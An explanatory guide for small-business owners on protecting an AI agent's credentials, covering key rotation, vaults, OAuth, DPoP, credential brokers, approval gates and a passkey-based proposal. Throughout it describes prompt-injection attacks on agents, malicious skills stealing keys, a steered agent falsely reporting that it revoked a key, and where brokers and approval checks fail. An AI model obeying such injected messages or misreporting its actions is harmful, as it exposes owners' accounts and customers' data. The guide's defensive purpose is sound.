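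Old and new credentials can't always overlap. For the calendar token, removing the app's access in the Google account probably ends all of the app's tokens, including any new one the owners created beforehand. A few minutes without the calendar do no harm, so the owners can remove the app's access first and then approve it again.

The mailbox password and Telegram token also change all at once. The owners should replace them at a quiet time of day, when one owner can watch for errors for the next hour.

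### When to do it again

ESIIL tells its staff to replace the agent's Slack tokens when a teammate leaves, when a token's permissions change, when the agent moves to a new machine, or when a token might have appeared in a screenshot, log or chat. This list also suits a small business, but how much to replace and what to do first depend on what happened.

| Event | What to replace | First step |
|---|---|---|
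| The installer finishes, or an assistant leaves | Everything that person saw or could open | Remove their accounts, sessions and remote access |
| Someone loses the computer or steals it | Every credential stored on it | Revoke them from another device, before making replacements |
| A skill or package looks suspicious | Everything that the agent's user account could read, including credentials the skill never used | Stop the agent and clean the machine |
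| A key appears in a log, screenshot or chat | That key, and anything else visible beside it | Revoke the key, then delete the message |
| The owners uninstall the agent | Nothing, except credentials that other programs share | List the agent's credentials before deleting its folder |

After a theft, the owners have to revoke the credentials first, because they can't clean a computer they no longer have. Disk encryption gives them more time, but the thief may have taken the computer while it was running and unlocked.

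GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* describes a button that permanently deletes all of a user's tokens and keys, but only members of companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can use it. The shop owners would have to delete theirs one at a time. Private DevOps reports that since August 2026 companies and organizations have also been able to act on one type of credential at a time, so they can delete an employee's access tokens without deleting their SSH keys.

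The steps in the row about uninstalling are easy to do in the wrong order. The agent's folder is often the only complete record of what the agent could reach, so an owner who deletes it before replacing the credentials may have to work from memory. At the shop, the calendar connection would be easy to forget because nobody ever typed a password for it.

### Who should do it

One of the owners should replace the credentials, and the other should check the list. The accounts are theirs, and nobody else needs to see the new credentials. If the original installer replaced them, the installer would have the new ones too. If the owners need technical help, a friend or a different technician can explain each step while an owner types and keeps the key off any shared screen.

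The agent can help prepare by naming the services it connects to and the settings files it uses. An owner can then compare its answer with the accounts' lists of keys and connected apps. The agent shouldn't create or enter the replacements, because each new key would pass through its context to the model provider. It would also need broader access to create keys. GitHub, for example, requires the account password before anyone can add an SSH key or authorize an app, and that password gives an agent more power than any token in the table.

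An agent steered by a stranger's message could also falsely report that it had revoked a key. Even an agent working properly would stop halfway if it deleted the API key it uses to call its model too early.

GitGuardian argues in the sponsored article that attackers now move so quickly that companies must automate replacement and revocation. That is probably right for a company with thousands of keys, but the automation can be ordinary software rather than an AI agent that reads outside text. GitHub automatically revokes published tokens under a fixed rule, and Slack's software development kit renews short-lived tokens without using a model. A business with six credentials can manage with a person, a written list and a reminder to check it whenever someone leaves.

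## Ways to give an agent access without handing it the credential

Replacing the shop's six credentials stops the installer's copies from working, but the agent then holds the new ones. Several arrangements reduce what the agent holds or take the credential away from it altogether. They appear here roughly in order of how hard they make it to copy a credential. Some that are weaker by that measure limit the damage better than the stronger ones, so most owners would combine a few.

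### Accounts that belong to the agent

The shop could open a mailbox for the agent and have the website's contact address deliver customer mail there. But the agent would still hold that mailbox's password, and an infostealer could copy it as easily as before and use it from any machine.

But the thief would get much less, because password-reset links for the shop's other accounts would still go to the owners' mailbox. The owners could also tell the agent's replies from their own, since the two would come from different accounts.

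The same approach works on GitHub. If the agent's account can reach only the website's repository, even a classic token can't open the owners' other private projects. An owner can also share the calendar with the agent's Google account and allow only viewing.

A spending limit does the same for money. If the shop's model key had a limit of $50 a month, a thief could run up about $50 a month in charges, as long as the provider enforced the limit promptly. The agent would also stop working once the key reached its limit, which would at least alert the owners.

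Neither measure stops a stranger from using e-mail to make the agent reveal or delete whatever is in its mailbox. Owners who copy years of old correspondence there for convenience lose much of the benefit.

### References to a vault

A vault is a program or service that stores credentials and releases them to programs it recognizes. With a vault, a settings file can contain a credential's name instead of the credential itself. OpenClaw calls such a reference a SecretRef. It can point to an environment variable, a separate file, OpenClaw's own store or an outside program. Password managers such as 1Password and Bitwarden connect in the last way.

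According to OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model*, the Gateway looks up the references when it starts and keeps the real values in memory. Later requests use these copies, so a vault outage doesn't interrupt the agent. For model-provider keys, most of the program handles only an encrypted placeholder, and OpenClaw swaps in the real key just before sending the request. Logs and error messages then contain the placeholder.

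This protects the file, because somebody who finds `openclaw.json` in a backup or a public repository gets only the names of the keys. It doesn't protect the running agent. The real key is still in the Gateway's memory, where malicious code running inside the Gateway could look for it, and OpenClaw says that SecretRefs "are not a process-isolation boundary". When OpenClaw uses a reference to start an MCP server, it can also pass the real value to the server as an environment variable. The agent in Microsoft's GitHub test found its key in an environment variable.

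References are also optional for each credential and don't support OAuth refresh tokens, so the shop's calendar token would stay where it was. Old plain-text copies remain readable until somebody deletes them. Under OpenClaw's criteria, a production setup is finished only when the audit finds no plain-text credentials and those that references don't support are isolated in some other way.

Access to the vault usually requires a credential too. OpenClaw's example for Bitwarden requires an access token that the Gateway can read, and a thief who copies that token can retrieve every secret it unlocks. Requiring a person to unlock the vault avoids this, but then the agent can't restart unattended.

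AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a version for coding agents in which the agent writes a reference into a command and a small wrapper program looks up the credential when the command runs. The plain-text credential exists only in the process the wrapper starts, so it doesn't enter the agent's context unless the command prints it. A separate check blocks the agent from requesting the credential directly, but that check is a plugin in the agent's own software.

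Some agent software still relies on file permissions alone to protect API keys. Docker's *Managing Secrets* describes a file where Docker Agent can keep keys in plain text, readable only by the owner's account. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents in sandboxes, used to work the same way. NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys*, a question-and-answer page dated 12 June 2026, still describes a plain-text file, but it was out of date. In May, NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* already described that file as a feature of earlier releases.

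NemoClaw now gives credentials to a separate gateway, which adds them to requests as they leave the sandbox. Owners who upgraded may still have the old credentials file. NVIDIA says that NemoClaw removes an entry only after confirming that it has moved to the gateway, and that entries NemoClaw doesn't recognize stay in the file.

### Delegated login with OAuth

OAuth changes both what the agent holds and where it is stored. The shop's calendar connection already uses OAuth. An owner approved a scope on Google's consent screen, so the agent holds an access token and a refresh token instead of the Google password.

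A thief who copies the access token can use it for at most an hour, but the refresh token is often on the same computer, and a thief who can use that one can keep getting new access tokens until the owner removes the app. Scopes also limit access only in the ways the service supports. An ordinary mail scope, for example, can't limit the agent to messages from the customer it is answering.

Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can keep the refresh token off the agent's computer. A program exchanges one token for another, which can identify both a person and the program acting on that person's behalf. A service that records both can distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's.

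Auth0, which sells login software, offers a product of this kind called Token Vault. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, Token Vault keeps the refresh tokens and issues short-lived tokens for one service at a time. To search mail, for example, the agent asks a command-line tool, which makes the request. The owner can connect or revoke each service, such as Gmail or Slack, separately.

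The tool also sends Gmail tokens only to Google's own addresses. Only the tool enforces this limit, so a copied token would still work at Google from any machine until it expired, although Auth0 presents the limit as protection even if a malicious skill gets hold of a token. A malicious skill on the same account could probably also run the tool to search the mail without copying a token. Auth0 now holds refresh tokens for many customers, which makes it the same kind of target that Drift was.

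For larger companies, another extension lets the company's login system decide which applications an agent can reach. *Agent Authenticator* notes that the extension depends on the user's login session and gives no evidence about the agent's own key or the machine it runs on.

### Tokens tied to a key

A token can be tied to the program that requested it, so that someone who steals only the token can't use it. IETF's *RFC 9449* defines a way to do this for access and refresh tokens, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program creates a pair of keys and proves that it has the private key when it asks for a token, and the login server links the token to the public key. With each request, the program sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key. The service refuses the token if the signature doesn't match the public key. *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*,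 in the documentation for the Spring programming framework, contrasts this with an ordinary bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

DPoP never sends the private key, so a server log or an intercepted request can expose the token without exposing the key. But an infostealer on the shop's computer can copy both if the key is in a file beside the token. DPoP works best when the key is in secure hardware that won't export it, though the OAuth standards don't say where a program must keep its keys. Even with such hardware, malware may be able to get it to sign requests while the malware is running on the computer.

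Owners can use DPoP only if the service supports it. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request. Most agent connections are far from requiring it, since only 8.5% of the MCP servers in Astrix's study used OAuth at all. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as many laptop apps, WorkOS says that refresh tokens must either be tied to the program with DPoP or a similar method, or change at every use.

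### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests. If the shop's agent needs to read the website's code on GitHub, for example, the broker adds the GitHub credential to the request. Anthropic recommends a broker for its coding agent and places it outside the boundary that contains the agent. OpenClaw also has a broker, which is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes how it works.

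1. An owner saves the GitHub token in OpenClaw's store as a protected secret and names the only host that may receive it, `api.github.com`. If the agent asked for the token, the owner types it into a masked prompt, so it doesn't enter the chat. OpenClaw now holds the token.
2. The agent runs a command. OpenClaw starts the command with a placeholder where the token would normally be, along with a random password for the broker that only this command receives.
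3. The command writes a request to GitHub that contains the placeholder and sends it to the broker, which runs on the same computer.
4. The broker checks the password, looks up the placeholder and compares the request's destination with the permitted host. It refuses the request unless they match exactly.
5. The broker puts the real token into the request and sends it to GitHub over an encrypted connection. The token has now been in the broker's memory and in the request, but not in the command.
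6. GitHub checks the token and answers. The answer goes back through the broker to the command, and from there into the agent's context.
7. The command ends, and OpenClaw cancels its password for the broker.

A stranger who persuades the agent to reveal its GitHub token gets only the placeholder, which GitHub would reject. With this setup, the attacker who asked METR's agent for its key would have received nothing that worked from another machine.

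Web requests are normally encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt them to find the placeholder. To allow this, OpenClaw creates a certificate and configures the commands it starts to trust that certificate. Programs that accept only a particular service's certificate won't work with the broker. The owner has to let them bypass it, which means the broker can't add a credential to their requests. Some programs also ignore the settings that direct them to a broker. Their requests fail because the placeholder isn't valid at the service, but the credential isn't exposed.

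OpenClaw's broker covers only commands that the Gateway runs. Commands in OpenClaw's ordinary sandbox get neither the placeholders nor the connection to the broker. The commands that can use the broker instead run on the Gateway's own machine, where they may be able to open other files, including the database that holds the store. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says restricting the agent's access to files is the sandbox's job.

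Docker's sandboxes for coding agents combine a sandbox with a broker. The agent works inside the sandbox, and the broker runs outside it on the host computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the broker usually recognizes a request's destination and overwrites the part that carries the credential, rather than looking for a placeholder. It can also handle an OAuth login on the host, so the token stays there too.

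Docker lists several exceptions. An add-on can request that the real OAuth tokens go into the sandbox. If the agent comes from a third party, an OAuth login made inside the sandbox leaves the real token there. On a Linux server without a desktop keychain, Docker stores the credentials on the host in a file protected by its permissions. Many rented servers would fall into this last case.

Other makers have adopted the same design. NVIDIA's gateway never displays a stored credential again, even to the owner, who can only replace or delete it. According to *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, Nous Research's documentation for the Hermes agent, the agent's sandbox normally holds real keys, which a manipulated agent could print. With the optional broker, the sandbox instead holds tokens that work only through that broker.

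These examples mainly handle web requests. If the shop's agent reads mail over IMAP, OpenClaw's broker can't add the mailbox password, so the agent would still hold the shop's most sensitive credential. The owners could switch to a mail skill that uses the provider's web interface, or put the mailbox behind the kind of tool described next.

### A broker prevents theft, not misuse

The broker in the GitHub example would also attach the token to a request that a stranger had caused the agent to make. It checks where the request is going but can't check why the agent is making it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, every request went to GitHub with a valid token, so a broker that allowed GitHub would have let them all through. OpenClaw says its broker doesn't "prevent misuse of an authorized service".

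Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the broker's list. If the shop's agent can post to GitHub, it can post a customer's address there. OpenClaw also mentions that a permitted service could return the credential in its response. For example, a test page might repeat the request back to the sender, which would put the token in the agent's context.

The remedy is to allow fewer actions. Anthropic describes a second kind of broker, in which the agent calls a tool and a program outside the agent's environment makes the request. The shop could use a mail tool that finds messages from one customer and saves replies as drafts. The tool would have no delete function, so the agent couldn't use it to delete mail even if a stranger's message told it to. This is close to Hardy's capabilities. But somebody has to write the tool and keep it free of bugs.

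### Asking a person first

An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. For example, if the agent asks to delete 40 messages, a program outside the model pauses the request until an owner reads it and approves or rejects it. Approval guards against misuse, which a broker doesn't, but it adds no protection against theft because the credential stays where it was, with the agent or with a broker.

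The pause has to come from software that the model can't bypass. Claude Code users can set rules that allow an action, block it or require approval first. In the default mode, Claude Code asks before the agent deletes its working folder or another critical path, even if a rule allows the deletion. Anthropic describes this check as a permission gate, not a sandbox, and it covers only the deletion commands that Claude Code recognizes.

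Auth0 recommends requiring confirmation before an agent deletes files, installs software, changes permissions or does anything that involves credentials. The shop might require it for deleting mail, forwarding mail outside the business and publishing changes to the website. A longer list would be safer only if the owners kept reading the requests. If the agent answered 60 messages a day and asked before each one, the owners would spend 20 minutes a day on approvals at 20 seconds per request. Almost all the requests would be harmless, and the owners would probably soon start approving them without looking. This is called approval fatigue, and it also leads people to choose "Always Allow".

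When an owner has to approve an agent's risky actions, the program that carries out the action should display the recipient, the attachment and the number of messages affected. If the model writes the summary instead, a manipulated model can describe a harmful action as routine. Requiring approval also makes the agent less useful for overnight work, because a risky request at 2 a.m. has to wait until somebody wakes up.

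### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, combines several of these ideas. The design starts from passkeys, which many people now use instead of passwords. A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer holds for one website. The device signs a challenge from the site after the user provides a fingerprint or PIN, and the browser identifies the site, so a fake one can't collect anything useful. An agent can't use passkeys because a person must approve each login.

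In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a different key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware. The owner then uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent is allowed and the actions that need fresh approval, and sets when the permission ends. The shop's mandate might let the agent propose changes to the website's repository until the end of March but require approval to publish them.

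To act, the agent asks the authenticator to sign a request. The runtime (the software that launches the agent and controls its connections) supplies the origin, which is the address of the service the agent is connected to. The model can't choose the origin, so a stranger who lures the agent to a fake GitHub gets no usable signature. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a description to the owner's phone before signing, and the owner's signature covers only that action. The service checks all of this and issues a short-lived token that DPoP ties to the agent's key.

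The agent never holds anything that could create a new token, and an infostealer finds no key in any file. The authenticator keeps a signed record of each action it allows or refuses, which would help owners establish what the agent did. When an agent passes a task to another agent, it can grant only equal or narrower permission.

Nobody has built a full version. Ganesan reports no measurements and calls the security analysis informal. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware running under the owner's account might be able to pose as the agent, though it couldn't forge an approval from the owner's phone. Someone with administrator rights could defeat the check. Services would also have to accept the new kind of login, and for those that don't, the design falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens.

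Ganesan's predictions about past incidents are a little optimistic. Ganesan lists the Shai-Hulud worm as "blocked" because publishing a package would need a person's approval, but the May 2026 wave ran during a genuine release, which a developer would probably have approved. Ganesan rates the GitHub MCP leak as "contained" because a mandate would limit the agent to named repositories. That limit depends on the owner naming only a few repositories, and the owner in the demonstration had connected them all.

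### The options side by side

The table compares the options on the four failure classes from *Agent Authenticator*. The ratings are based on how each option works, since nobody has tested the options against one another.

| Option | Bearer secrets within reach | Safeguards inside the agent | Over-broad scope | Missing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accounts and spending limits | No help | Helps; the service enforces the limits | Helps | Helps; the agent's actions carry its own account name |
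| Vault references | Helps with files, not with the running agent | No help | No help | No help |
| OAuth | Partial; access tokens expire, but refresh tokens last | Helps; the service enforces the scope | Helps where the service offers narrow scopes | Partial; better with token exchange |
| DPoP | Helps if the key is out of a thief's reach | No help | No help | Partial; identifies a key, not a person |
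| Credential broker | Helps; the agent can't copy the credential | Partial; the broker checks destinations | Little help, unless it also limits actions | Partial; the broker can keep a log |
| Human approval | No help | Helps only if it runs outside the agent | Partial; covers the listed actions | Helps if it records who approved |
| Agent Authenticator (design only) | Helps | Helps | Helps if the mandate is narrow | Helps |

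Ganesan argues that no existing mechanism covers all four classes, and the table supports this for each mechanism on its own. But an agent with its own GitHub account, a token limited to one repository, a broker to hold the token and an approval step before publishing would have at least partial protection in every column, using tools that exist now.

### Is the fault in storage or in delegation?

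Auth0 argues that storing credentials more securely doesn't solve the underlying problem. Its example is ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 that put malicious skills on ClawHub. Auth0 says researchers first found 341 and the number later passed 800, about 20% of the catalogue. Nearly all of them targeted the plain-text file where OpenClaw kept keys. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. Keys that users had deleted were still in backup files.

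According to Auth0, encrypting that file or moving the keys to a vault would have changed little, because a malicious skill would still have had the same access as every other skill. The agent lacked delegation, a way to give one skill permission to read the calendar and nothing more. Auth0 compares this with phones, where an app allowed to use the camera still can't read the contacts. Auth0 sells delegation software, which it discloses in the article.

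The argument is right about skills. SecretRefs improve storage but leave scope unchanged, and a skill that can make the agent act can use any credential the agent can use. But storage still matters for other thefts because it affects whether a thief gets a credential, while delegation determines how much access the credential gives. The infostealer that Hudson Rock found copied whole files, so it would also take any narrowly scoped tokens in them. Drift's customers had delegated access through OAuth, as Auth0 recommends, and the attackers stole the tokens from the company that held them.

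Neither one protects against a stranger steering the agent within its permitted scope. To address this, Auth0 offers another product that can limit an agent to, for example, one folder of documents. That would reduce the problem, but a customer-service agent that can read two customers' messages could still give one customer's details to the other.

### What each option costs

Separate accounts take an afternoon to set up, and some services charge for each additional account. Narrower tokens take a little longer because the owners have to find out what the agent needs, usually by seeing which tasks fail. A broker takes more work because the owners have to list the hosts for each credential, restart the Gateway and deal with programs that don't trust the new certificate. With OpenClaw's broker, a changed credential reaches only commands started in a new run, so a long-running background command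 may keep using the old one until somebody stops it.

Some services offer few ways to limit a credential's access. Telegram's bot tokens, for example, have no scopes. The shop could keep the token out of the settings file by having the Gateway read it through a SecretRef, but it couldn't restrict what the token allows. A mailbox password can't be restricted either.

For the two owners, the agent's own mailbox and a spending limit are probably worth setting up first, since neither requires a terminal. The GitHub token is the best candidate for a broker because it travels in web requests to a known host. The owners then have to decide whether the agent sends its replies or saves them as drafts. Saving drafts would stop a stranger's e-mail from making the agent mail out private information, but an owner would have to read and send every reply.
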